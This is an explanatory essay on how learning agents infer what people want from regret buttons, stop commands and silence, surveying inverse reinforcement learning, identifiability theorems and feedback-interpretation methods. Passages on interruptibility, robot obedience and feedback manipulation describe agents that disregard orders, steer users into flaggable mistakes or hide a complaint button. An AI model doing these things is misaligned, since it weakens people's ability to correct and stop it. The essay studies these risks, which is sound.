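# Buttons and Feedback Signals for Flagging a Bad Decision, and What a Learning Agent Can Infer from Them

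## What it means to flag a bad decision

People let software choose what they read, which route they drive and what they have for dinner. The software has to infer what its users want, largely from their choices. Many systems also have a button, rating or stop control that lets a person mark a particular decision as bad. That signal is a flag, and the device or screen that carries it to the learning system is a flag channel. Examples of flags include a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, a tap on "see less often" in a content feed, and a safety driver's stop command to a robot car. What a learner can infer from a flag depends on what it assumes about the person who gave it.

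An assistant handles a user's evening food orders. Over ten evenings, the user orders cake eight times and fruit twice. After every order, the screen shows a button labelled "that was a mistake", and the user presses it after six of the eight cake orders. What should the assistant conclude?

Suppose a user orders cake eight times and later flags six of those orders as bad decisions. The orders suggest that the user likes cake, but the flags suggest that they would rather have skipped most of it. The same record also fits a user who loves cake but got six stale slices, or one who feels they ought to look sorry about dessert. The assistant should start suggesting fruit if the user regrets eating cake, but should find a better bakery if the slices were stale.

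### Inferring a reward function from choices

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or course of action according to how much a person values it, such as 1 for fruit and 2 for cake. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem by having the learner infer the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

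An assistant that simply copied this user would order cake on eight evenings in ten, including when that is a mistake. To do better than the person it watches, a learner needs some account of where that person goes wrong. For this reason, Paul Christiano has urged researchers on goal inference to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes.

Ng and Russell's definition leaves no room for mistakes because it assumes that behaviour is optimal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) allows for mistakes by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any bias, forgetfulness or good sense the person has. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, and the paper proves that behaviour alone cannot separate the two parts, so the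 learner has to assume something about the planner.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality: people tend to pick the better option, and they slip more often when the options are close. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use,

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × its reward)

where β, the rationality coefficient, is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. Put fruit at 1 and cake at 2. With β = 0 the user orders cake half the time, at random. With β = 1 the figure is 73%, and with β = 3 it is 95%.

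The formula can also be used to infer rewards from choices. If a user orders cake 80% of the time, β × (cake's reward − fruit's reward) must be about 1.39. The reward gap could be 1.39 with β = 1, or 0.46 with β = 3. The orders determine only the product, so we can't use them to tell a mild preference that the user follows reliably from a strong one that the user follows carelessly.

A worse problem is that for any β above zero, the formula makes the better option the likelier one. A learner that uses this formula can explain the two fruit evenings as slips, but it struggles to explain the eight cakes that way. The closest it can get to a user who prefers fruit is one who tosses a coin every evening, and that user would choose cake exactly eight times in ten only about 4% of the time, compared with about 30% for a user who tends to choose cake four times in five.

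*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still miss what the person values. The paper describes a planner that can give in to temptation because it discounts a delayed reward steeply against one close at hand. A learner using this planner was given three episodes in which a diner goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. Without temptation in the planner, the same episodes suggested that the diner prefers donuts.

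People reason in a similar way. In an experiment with 120 participants, Evans and colleagues showed one group two episodes in which a diner went to the café, then a third in which the diner set out for the café but turned off into a donut shop. This group rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation, though the first two episodes were a strong hint. The probability of 0.59 is also not far from even odds, and it was inferred using the kind of planner that Evans and colleagues allowed for, without any feedback from the diner. The cake user's six presses provide that kind of direct feedback.

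### What a flag can be about

In the cake case, the user orders the cake and then presses the button to flag their own choice. The order suggests that they wanted the cake, and the press suggests that ordering it was a mistake, so the learner has to decide how far to trust each. If the assistant instead orders the cake unasked and the user presses the same button, the press flags the assistant's decision and is the only user behaviour the learner has to interpret.

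Much of the formal work deals with flags on an agent's actions. Jeon and colleagues, citing studies of how people train robots, treat a punishment as a comparison with what the person had expected. If a thumbs-down works the same way, it is not a low mark on an absolute scale, and a user with low expectations won't flag an answer that a demanding user would.

A flag may also concern either the decision or the way things turned out. Take a lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 1,000 with a chance of one in a thousand. On average the buyer loses 1, and not buying loses nothing. Buying therefore has a shortfall of 1, where

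shortfall = value of acting as well as possible from here − value of taking this action and acting as well as possible afterwards

Buying a lottery ticket has the same shortfall whether the ticket wins or loses. Someone who judges decisions would therefore flag the purchase even if the ticket won, but someone who judges outcomes would not. Buying a slice from a normally good bakery and finding it stale is the opposite case, a sound decision that ended badly. In machine learning, shortfall is called regret, which is confusing here because a person can feel a lot of regret over an action with no shortfall. The post *Normative assumptions* proposes learning from expressions of regret, and specifies that it means the human emotion.

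*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two cars in a case that involves no luck. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has lost fewer points so far, but the scraped car has the smaller shortfall, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer it. They collected comparisons from people in a simple grid-based driving game and found that shortfall predicted the answers better than points did. The game involved no chance, so this result doesn't settle the lottery question. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge by either measure, and that training or interface design can influence which one they use.

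The question is still open for language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who rate a model's answers compare them with a better answer they have in mind, and bases a training method on that interpretation.

The scope of a flag can also be unclear. "That was a mistake" may refer to tonight's cake, cake on weekdays, or all cake. Jeon and colleagues want robots to generalise, so that when someone pushes a robot's arm away, the robot changes its current movement and also learns about the person's wider preferences. Generalising is less safe with cake, because the two slices that the user did not flag may have been for a birthday, which a rule against cake would have spoiled.

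### Evidence and command

Some flags are commands. A person who presses a stop button wants the machine to stop, whatever it may later learn from the event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent at any point, through mechanisms that are outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, sets the goal of agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". One way to achieve this is to prevent interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, under which the agent should learn the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

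Jeon and colleagues argue that if someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, and should avoid it next time. This inference requires a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is the options the learner assumes the person was choosing between, in this case switching the robot off or doing nothing. The grounding is the rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. "Off" stands for what the robot had done up to the press, followed by standing still, and "nothing" stands for the robot carrying on as planned. The robot can then infer from the press that the person preferred the first behaviour to the second.

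An agent that treats an order as evidence of what a person wants may find reasons to disregard it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows the orders exactly, provided its model of those people is right. In their example, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The car has to tell these cases apart, and since its model of people will be wrong somewhere, Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience.

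One press of a plain stop button can often serve as both an instruction and evidence. The machine halts at once, whatever the reason for the press, and the learner works out afterwards how much to change its estimate of the reward function. The cake button comes too late to stop anything. Pressing it gives the learner evidence, but the user may well also mean it as an instruction, something like "don't let me do this again".

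### Silence

The choice set for the off switch includes doing nothing, so on this account a person who leaves the robot running has also made a choice. Silence, the absence of a flag when the person could have given one, may therefore be evidence too. The cake record holds two silences after cake and two after fruit. The user may have been content, or may have put the phone away, in which case pressing was not an option and the learner has the wrong choice set. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since nobody observes an implicit choice set directly. A user who was silent may also have complained elsewhere, for example by ringing the bakery.

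### What has to hold for a press to count

To treat a press as evidence that a particular decision was bad, a learner relies on five assumptions about the person:

1. The person noticed the decision. A user who never saw that the assistant had doubled the portion cannot flag the doubling.
2. The person understood the situation well enough to tell a bad decision from a good one. Knox and colleagues make this assumption openly, and expect it to hold less well where people have less expertise.
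3. The person meant the action the learner thinks they meant. A press at nine in the evening may concern the cake, the delivery fee or the wine. *Normative assumptions* raises the same doubt about someone who is unhappy with a present: are they talking about that gift or another one?
4. The person pressed because the decision was bad. People also say things out of politeness, or by accident, or to teach the machine a lesson. One commenter on *Normative assumptions* imagines a person who regrets every choice they make, and whose regret therefore carries no information.
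5. The agent did not influence the press, or set up the mistake behind it. If an assistant's training rewarded presses, it could collect more of them by putting cake at the top of the menu. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a general version, in which an agent steers people into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function.

If all five hold, the assistant can conclude that on six evenings the user made a choice that was bad by their own standards, and that the eight orders are poor evidence of a wish for more cake. If the fourth fails and the presses are a show of guilt, the orders are better evidence than the presses of what the user wants. The assistant can't tell which of these users it has from the number of orders and presses alone.

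A proof can show what follows if people behave as the model supposes, but testing whether they do takes a different kind of research. Knox and colleagues prove, for instance, that if people made comparisons by shortfall, a learner with unlimited comparisons could recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

In a simulation, researchers write the true reward function themselves, so they can measure exactly how far the learner's estimate is from it. But the simulated person makes only the errors that the researchers programmed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) tests learners that are wrong about which options a person had, and leaves drawing those options from actual human biases for later work.

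Participants in experiments are open to suggestion. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught one group to calculate shortfall step by step, corrected their practice answers, and told them not to pick a path merely because it had the higher score so far. Interface designers can evidently try to shape what feedback is about, but answers from people coached this way are weak evidence of what an ordinary user means by pressing a button.

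Deployed systems record feedback from enormous numbers of ordinary users. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) used one strong explicit signal, of the "don't show me this" kind, to work out what likes, clicks and shares revealed about value to the user, and applied the method to millions of people on Twitter. An anchor signal is one like this, whose meaning the learner takes as known and uses to interpret all the other signals. Because there was no record of what these users really valued, Milli had to judge qualitatively how well the result matched the intended notion of value.

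## Why observed choices do not settle what a person wants, and what stated regret adds

Suppose the food assistant had watched its user for so long that it could predict every order in every situation. The learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof can already predict this much and still cannot work out what the person wants, so more observations would not help.

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a simple machine that presses button A repeatedly. When an outsider flips a switch, it moves to button B, and the next flip sends it back to A. One observer could say that the machine wants to press A and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might override a person. Another could say that it wants to press B and the switch frees it, as a good excuse frees someone from a social obligation. A third could say that the switch changes what the machine enjoys. All three accounts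 fit, even though nothing about the machine is hidden.

### Why every reward function fits

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person when together they produce exactly what that person does. The learner has to find the right compatible pair.

A person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs whatever the person really does. This is true even of a reward function on which cake is the worst food in the world.

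Every explanation also has a mirror image. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p that treats a reward function the way p would treat its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R)

If a person's recorded choices fit a rational person with reward function R, they also fit an anti-rational person with reward function −R, who wants the opposite and always picks what they like least. The formula for noisy rationality has the same symmetry. A user with β = 1.39 who values cake at 2 and fruit at 1 orders cake 80% of the time, and so does a user with β = −1.39 who values cake at −2 and fruit at −1. Researchers who take β to be positive are therefore assuming something they could not have learned from any record of orders.

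The obvious reply is that anti-rational people are a silly hypothesis, and that a learner should prefer simple explanations to silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann take this reply seriously, and most of their paper is about it. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

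- a planner that outputs the person's behaviour whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else
- the mirror image of that second pair

Each of these absurd accounts is a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A believable account of the cake user would be longer, because it would also have to include where the user goes wrong and by how much. A learner that favours simpler accounts will therefore tend to choose the absurd ones.

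The claims that every reward function fits and that every pair has a mirror image are theorems with very short proofs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the believable pair is longer than the absurd ones, and they concede that their argument would fail if there were a simple way to infer a person's errors from their behaviour. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the believable pair is a single symbol. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's post, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive for the complexity penalties used in practical machine learning.

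I don't think these gaps do much to avoid the problem. Even if the believable pair were the simplest, its mirror image, which has the opposite reward function, would be only a couple of minus signs longer.

 Ruling out the mirror image takes some other reason for thinking that people tend to want what they pursue.

The possible loss is large, at least in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

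Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but her calculation uses the cards in the first and Bob's manner in the second. To use this difference, though, an observer has to know which part of Alice's brain represents her chance of winning, which requires a further interpretation.

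### A press is more behaviour

The theorem still applies when the learner can also observe presses of a "that was a mistake" button, because it covers anything a person might do. Having just received cake is a situation, and pressing the button is an action available in it, so a complete description of the user's behaviour includes when they press.

Take a simpler user than before, who orders cake every evening and presses the button every time. The natural explanation is that this user prefers fruit, gives in when ordering, and then reports the lapse honestly. Its mirror image fits equally well:

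| | Natural explanation | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Dessert the user prefers | Fruit | Cake |
| What the user would like to do after cake | Press | Stay silent |
| Ordering | Goes wrong | Goes right |
| Pressing | Goes right | Goes wrong |

Both columns predict the same orders and the same presses as long as the user keeps eating. More presses therefore won't show which column is correct, and neither will a second button for reporting whether the first press was sincere.

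A normative assumption separates them, for instance that a press after cake means the user would rather not have ordered it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. Everyone in the room concludes that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. By the theorem, nobody could reach that conclusion without first assuming that these signs of shame and regret carry information about reward.

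### The sword and the phone

Armstrong has worked out how much the assumption of accurate regret achieves in a very small case. A person receives either a sword or a phone, with equal chances, and then says "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says they are happy after a sword and unhappy after a phone. Their reward function has four coefficients, any of which can be negative:

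- a: how much more they value the sword than the phone
- b: how much more they value saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whatever the gift
- c: an amount added to b if they got the sword
- d: an amount added to b if they got the phone

The last three treat the words as meaningless actions that a person may enjoy or dislike performing. Armstrong allows only two planners, one fully rational and the other fully anti-rational.

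After a sword, saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" is worth b + c. A rational person who says "happy" must therefore have b + c of at least zero. After a phone, the same words are worth b + d, and a rational person who says "unhappy" must have b + d of at most zero. For an anti-rational person both conditions flip. So the learner has two possibilities left:

rational, with c ≥ −b ≥ d

anti-rational, with c ≤ −b ≤ d

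The coefficient a appears in neither line. The gift arrived by chance, so nothing the person did depended on which one they wanted. A rational person who wants the phone but enjoys pretending otherwise would say the same things.

Assuming that stated regret is accurate adds a ≥ 0 to both lines. The learner can now infer that the person likes the sword at least as much as the phone, which is what it needed to choose presents, but it still can't tell whether the person is rational. For example, an anti-rational person with b = 0, c = −1 and d = 1 wants the sword and would also like to lie about it. Because they always choose the worse option, they tell the truth every time, which Armstrong describes as failing spectacularly at lying.

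To deal with the failed liar, Armstrong lets the person act before the gift arrives, in ways that raise or lower the chance of a sword. Someone who tries to get the sword and then says they are pleased with it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and then says they wanted it looks anti-rational. The extra decision also makes mixed planners possible, such as one that is rational about getting gifts but anti-rational about discussing them. Mixed planners can still fit the behaviour, but they take longer to describe, so if the person keeps pursuing the sword in many variants of the experiment, a preference for simplicity now favours the rational reading.

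Simplicity helps here, although it failed before, because the regret assumption (a ≥ 0) has already ruled out the mirror image, in which an anti-rational person chases the sword but wants the phone. This leaves only the lopsided planners to exclude by simplicity.

The cake user is a harder case because their button presses conflict with their orders. If a press means that the user prefers fruit, then the user who orders cake every evening keeps choosing the worse dessert. The simplest planner that fits is fully anti-rational, so the user wants fruit but orders cake, and wants to stay silent but presses the button. The natural explanation needs a planner that is bad at ordering but good at pressing. Both explanations imply that the user prefers fruit, but a learner that adopted the anti-rational planner might also conclude that the user hates the wine, the films and the route home that they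 choose. To avoid this, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that silence after choosing a wine means the user was content with it, or that people make particular kinds of mistakes rather than choosing badly in everything. A mistake button records only complaints, whereas Armstrong's person comments on both gifts.

### Assumptions that help to define a reward function

Armstrong concludes that a normative assumption is part of the procedure that defines a person's reward function, rather than a tool for finding one that already existed. In his view, no observation can show the regret assumption to be correct, and the only test is whether we find the resulting definition of what the person wants acceptable.

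This goes further than the theorem, which shows that behaviour can't identify a person's reward function but leaves open that the person has a definite one. The difference matters little to someone designing an assistant, who either way has to choose the assumption and can't check it against the order history.

The choice is not arbitrary, however. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often call their own and each other's behaviour irrational, and often agree about it, so they must share normative assumptions. In anchoring, for example, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, and almost nobody defends this as an expression of what they value. Armstrong asks us to imagine the same increase with other causes. If the buyer pays more because the seller complimented them, the case for calling it a mistake is weaker. If the exchange is being broadcast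 publicly, paying more may be sensible. We judge the same behaviour differently in these three cases because we think some influences should matter to a buyer more than others.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* applies this to the conflict between what people say and what they do. It considers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine assumes that the person knows their true reward function and wants to maximise it. People don't fit that description, so the machine could legitimately take either their choices or their statements as showing their real preferences, and nothing in the method favours one over the other. The post proposes starting from the preferences that a person's choices reveal and subtracting their biases, where something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. The cake user's button presses would identify which biases to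 subtract.

### Politeness, context and asking again

Armstrong is lukewarm about the regret assumption. Whether an expression of regret is accurate depends on whether the person is speaking privately or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. In the sword example, a large b represents politeness. With b at 3, c at 1 and d at −1, saying "happy" is worth 4 after a sword and 2 after a phone, so a rational person says it after either gift, and the learner can't infer which one they wanted.

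To restrict the assumption to contexts where people are sincere, the designer would need a long, complicated description to cover those contexts fully. The argument from simplicity worked only because "stated regret is accurate" is short. With enough exceptions, the learner again has to separate real preferences from complicated noise and bias. Armstrong concludes that the assumption helps somewhat if regret is often accurate, but that getting more from it would require understanding regret much better.

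Armstrong also warns against an agent that merely minimises expressed regret. The cake assistant could avoid all complaints by making the button hard to find. He proposes balancing the assumption about regret against others, so that the agent never relies on a fall in complaints alone.

Armstrong proposes handling insincere regret by asking people whether the regret they expressed on a particular occasion was genuine, and whether someone else's was. If the learner assumes that the answers are correct, it can learn in more detail when regret counts. But the answers are also behaviour. A person who feels they ought to look sorry about dessert may also feel they ought to say they meant it, and then the learner needs to ask about that answer too. Armstrong recognises this regress. He remarks that using a database of human statements labelled as lies or half-truths is just asking humans again,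 and that if other people do the labelling, their biases determine which of the speaker's statements count.

One of a person's higher-level opinions can also override another. In an example from *Learning (meta-)preferences*, many people would endorse the principle that a choice between two desserts should not depend on a third that they don't take. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks this principle, and most people would side with the guest. Because an AI can influence which preferences a person endorses by choosing the questions, the post suggests learning from data that the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

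Armstrong later suggested that designers first pick out the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, train a system to recognise these, and only then apply it to human answers. He admits that the system would also have to learn to recognise emotions from human labels, but argues that some questions get more useful answers than others. That is reasonable, but it means the designer decides where the regress stops.

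### Asking before the temptation arrives

Milli gives a more specific account of how people go wrong. A dieter hides the Oreos at the back of the cupboard but occasionally gives in and eats some. A robot that treats every choice as evidence of what the dieter wants may try to help by moving the packet to the kitchen table. Milli wants the robot to learn the dieter's reflective preferences, the ones they hold when nothing is tempting them, and asks what feedback would let it do so.

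The thesis uses a theory by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which a person acts in two stages. At home, they choose a menu, for instance by picking a restaurant. Later, with the desserts in front of them, they choose from that menu. Each item has a value, which is how good the person thinks it is on reflection, and a temptation. At the table, the person takes the item with the highest value plus temptation. At home, they judge a whole menu by

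worth of a menu = highest (value + temptation) on it − highest temptation on it

The subtraction explains why someone may prefer a shorter menu. It also means that a temptation can leave a person worse off even when they resist it. For example, someone enjoys a salad less if they had to turn down cake to have it.

Knowing the form of the error is not enough to learn from orders. Milli proves that, for any set of choices from menus, there is another possible person who would make all the same choices and whose reflective ranking of the items is exactly reversed. Two users with the following numbers show how:

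| | Tempted user | Cake lover |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit: value + temptation | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Cake: value + temptation | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Order when both are available | Cake | Cake |
| Worth of a fruit-only menu | 3 | 1 |
| Worth of a cake-only menu | 1 | 3 |
| Worth of a menu with both | 1 | 3 |

Both users have the same order history, but the tempted user would rather have a menu without cake, and the cake lover would rather have one with it. Milli therefore has the learner ask which of two menus the person prefers. For any two desserts, two such comparisons are enough to tell which one the person would order and which one tempts them more. Ten desserts make 1,023 possible menus, but how much the person values a menu depends only on the item they would take and the item that tempts them most, so at most 55 menus need comparing. For n items, the number of comparisons grows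 in proportion to n² log n, or n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

The method depends on the person being what economists call sophisticated. They have to answer when they are not tempted and foresee what they will do when they are. If the tempted user wrongly believes that they can ignore the cake, they will say that a menu with both desserts is as good as one with only fruit, and the learner will conclude that cake is no temptation and leave it on the list. Choosing between a fruit-only and a cake-only menu is less demanding because it requires a calm answer but no forecast. Milli's proofs also assume that people answer without errors, and the work includes no experiments with human participants. Milli does cite studies in which restricting their own options in advance helped people eat better, save more and smoke less, which gives some outside support to the idea that people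 foresee temptation.

The timing of a question matters a great deal in this theory. The user presses the cake button after dessert, a stage the theory doesn't include, so Milli's guarantee doesn't cover it. An assistant designed to keep the guarantee would do better to ask in the morning whether that evening's list should include cake.

### Modelling the mistake directly

A learner can also infer what a person wants without asking questions if its designers can specify in advance how the person errs. Evans and colleagues did this by including temptation in their model of how the café diner plans.

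*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) looks at mistakes that come from inexperience. In its example, a user of a film service tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. The early choices are poor evidence of the user's taste, and an observer who sees only the choices has to infer what the user will turn out to want.

They model such a person in two ways. In one, they assume only that the person's average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then find the person's best option by guessing that the person wants whatever they chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning. But the observer can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who orders cake every night from the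 start may like only cake, or may like all desserts equally and have no reason to switch, and no observer can tell which from the orders alone.

The other model makes stronger assumptions, which let the observer infer more. At each moment the person chooses by noisy rationality, using their current estimate of how rewarding each option is, and these estimates approach the truth. An observer who knows β can then work out the rewards from how often the person chooses each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero once the person has tried every option. They acknowledge that assuming the person ends up with perfect estimates of their own rewards leaves out the limits of real human reasoning.

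Neither model fits a person who knows what is good for them and keeps choosing something else. If the tempted user orders cake for forty evenings, the gap between what they choose and what is good for them never shrinks, and an observer who assumes it does will conclude that they want cake. An observer who expects temptation could make the opposite mistake with a newcomer who spends a week trying desserts to learn what they like, and treat this as weakness of will.

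Button presses can provide evidence that the orders do not. If the user presses the button after the early cakes and then switches to fruit, inexperience is a good explanation. If the user keeps ordering cake and pressing the button for forty evenings, temptation is more likely, provided the presses are sincere.

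## How a learner can calculate what a press, or silence, says

Even if the presses are sincere, the learner needs to know how likely a press would be under each account of what the person wants. It then gives more credence to the accounts that make the press more likely and less to the others. Researchers have proposed several ways to interpret a press, which differ mainly in what they assume the person is comparing the flagged action with. Suppose, for example, that the assistant orders dessert unasked and the user presses the button to flag that decision.

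### Rewards and labels

The simplest approach treats the person's signal as a score. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and then, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), picks the action with the highest predicted score. If an approval counts as +1 and a press as −1, and the user has approved of four cakes and flagged six, the predicted score for cake is −0.2. The assistant will order fruit instead if its predicted score is higher.

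An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize total reward over time, but TAMER does not add up future signals. It assumes that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects, so each signal is a full assessment of the action. Suppose someone teaching a robot to walk through a door approves of every step forward and ignores the steps back. A robot that maximized the sum of these signals would pace back and forth and never leave the room.

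The cake button can only signal disapproval, so the designer has to decide how to score silence. If a press counts as −1 and silence as 0, six presses after ten cakes give cake an average score of −0.6. If the learner leaves the silent evenings out, the score is −1. In both cases the score predicts whether the user will press the button, not whether they like the dish, so a dish that the user dislikes but never flags will score well.

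Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each signal as a label that marks an action as right or wrong, and they allow for some of the labels being mistaken. Let C be the person's consistency, meaning the probability that any one label is correct. If the learner starts with even odds, then

probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose the user has flagged an action twice and never approved of it, so Δ is −2. If the user is 80% consistent, a right action would get two wrong labels with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a wrong action would get them with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that the action was right is therefore 0.04 / 0.68, or 6%. For a user who is only 60% consistent, it is 31%. Five presses and three approvals give the same answers as two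 presses, because each approval cancels a press.

Griffith and colleagues claimed that their method does not convert feedback into rewards or values. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect does this. The count resembles a score, but it measures how sure the learner is about which choice is better, not how much better it is. After ten net presses from a user who is 80% consistent, the learner is almost certain that cake was the wrong choice, but it can't tell whether cake was slightly worse than fruit or a disaster. It can therefore choose fruit when the two cost the same, but it can't decide whether fruit is worth a higher delivery fee.

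The formula also requires the designer to make a normative assumption that C is above one half. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and at C = 0.2 two presses raise the chance that the action was right to 94%. If the user labels the same dishes repeatedly, the learner can see how often the labels agree, but it can't tell whether C is above or below one half, because a user who is right 80% of the time agrees with themselves exactly as often as one who is right 20% of the time.

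In their abstract, Griffith and colleagues report that their method works well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. They tested it on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the labels came from a simulated person. The formula assumes that errors in the labels are independent. A real user who has mistaken a sugar-free cake for an ordinary one may flag it ten times for the same wrong reason, and the formula would count those flags as ten independent pieces of evidence.

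### Compared with what?

TAMER and policy shaping both suit a user whose verdict on cake stays the same from one week to the next, apart from random slips. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue, partly from experiments with people, that a person's verdict depends on how the agent is currently behaving. On this account a signal reflects

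advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent usually does here

Suppose fruit is worth 3 to the user, cake 2 and stale bread 0. In the first month, the assistant serves stale bread on four evenings in five and cake on the fifth. The average is 0.4, so cake is 1.6 better than usual and the user approves of it. In the third month, the assistant serves fruit on nine evenings in ten and cake on the tenth. The average is now 2.9, so cake is 0.9 worse than usual and the user flags it, although their tastes have not changed.

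TAMER would average these signals, and under policy shaping they would cancel out. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, makes an action more or less frequent as each signal arrives, so the early approval moves the assistant away from stale bread and the later press moves it towards fruit. If the user could have had fruit all along, cake had a shortfall of 1 in both months, and a user who judged by shortfall would have flagged it both times.

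In reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, a press is a choice between two courses of action, which for the off switch are halting now and carrying on. The formula for noisy rationality then gives

probability of "off" = exp(β × reward of halting now) / [exp(β × reward of halting now) + exp(β × reward of carrying on)]

When a person can reward or punish a robot for something it has done, the choice set is those two signals. Rewarding stands for what the robot did, and punishing stands for what the person had expected it to do:

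probability of punishing = exp(β × reward of the expected course) / [exp(β × reward of the expected course) + exp(β × reward of the actual course)]

The two formulas have the same form but can give very different probabilities. Suppose the user expected fruit, worth 3, and the assistant is ordering cake, worth 2, while having no dessert is worth 0. With β = 1, the user would punish the assistant 73% of the time but would press "off" only 12% of the time. If the user meant the press as a complaint and the assistant treats it as a command to stop, the assistant will conclude that the user would probably rather have no dessert. It may then stop ordering dessert, even though the user likes cake and was hoping for fruit.

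| How the learner interprets the press | What a press about cake implies |
|---|---|
| As a reward (TAMER) | Cake tends to get a low score |
| As a noisy label (policy shaping) | Cake was probably the wrong choice |
| Relative to the agent's habits | Cake is worse than the assistant's usual dessert |
| As a stop | Cake is worse than halting the order |
| As a punishment | Cake is worse than what the user expected |

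The punishment formula requires the learner to guess what the person expected, which it may never have observed. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) suggests an interpretation that avoids this guess by ranking everything the person punished below everything they rewarded. The paper describes this interpretation as speculative and does not test it. For the user whose standards rose, it would wrongly rank the cakes from the first month above identical cakes from the third.

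### Working out one update

Once a learner has a formula for the probability of a press, it can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the person would act as they did if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The assistant is about to order a large cake for a party, and it has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the user doesn't want the cake and carrying on is worth −2. Under the second, the user does want it and carrying on is worth +2. Stopping is worth 0 under both, and β is 1. The stop formula gives these probabilities:

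| | Press | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on is worth −2 | 88% | 12% |
| Carrying on is worth +2 | 12% | 88% |

If the user presses, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 88%. If the user stays silent, it falls to 12%. A press and a silence are equally strong evidence here because the value of stopping is exactly halfway between the two possible values of carrying on.

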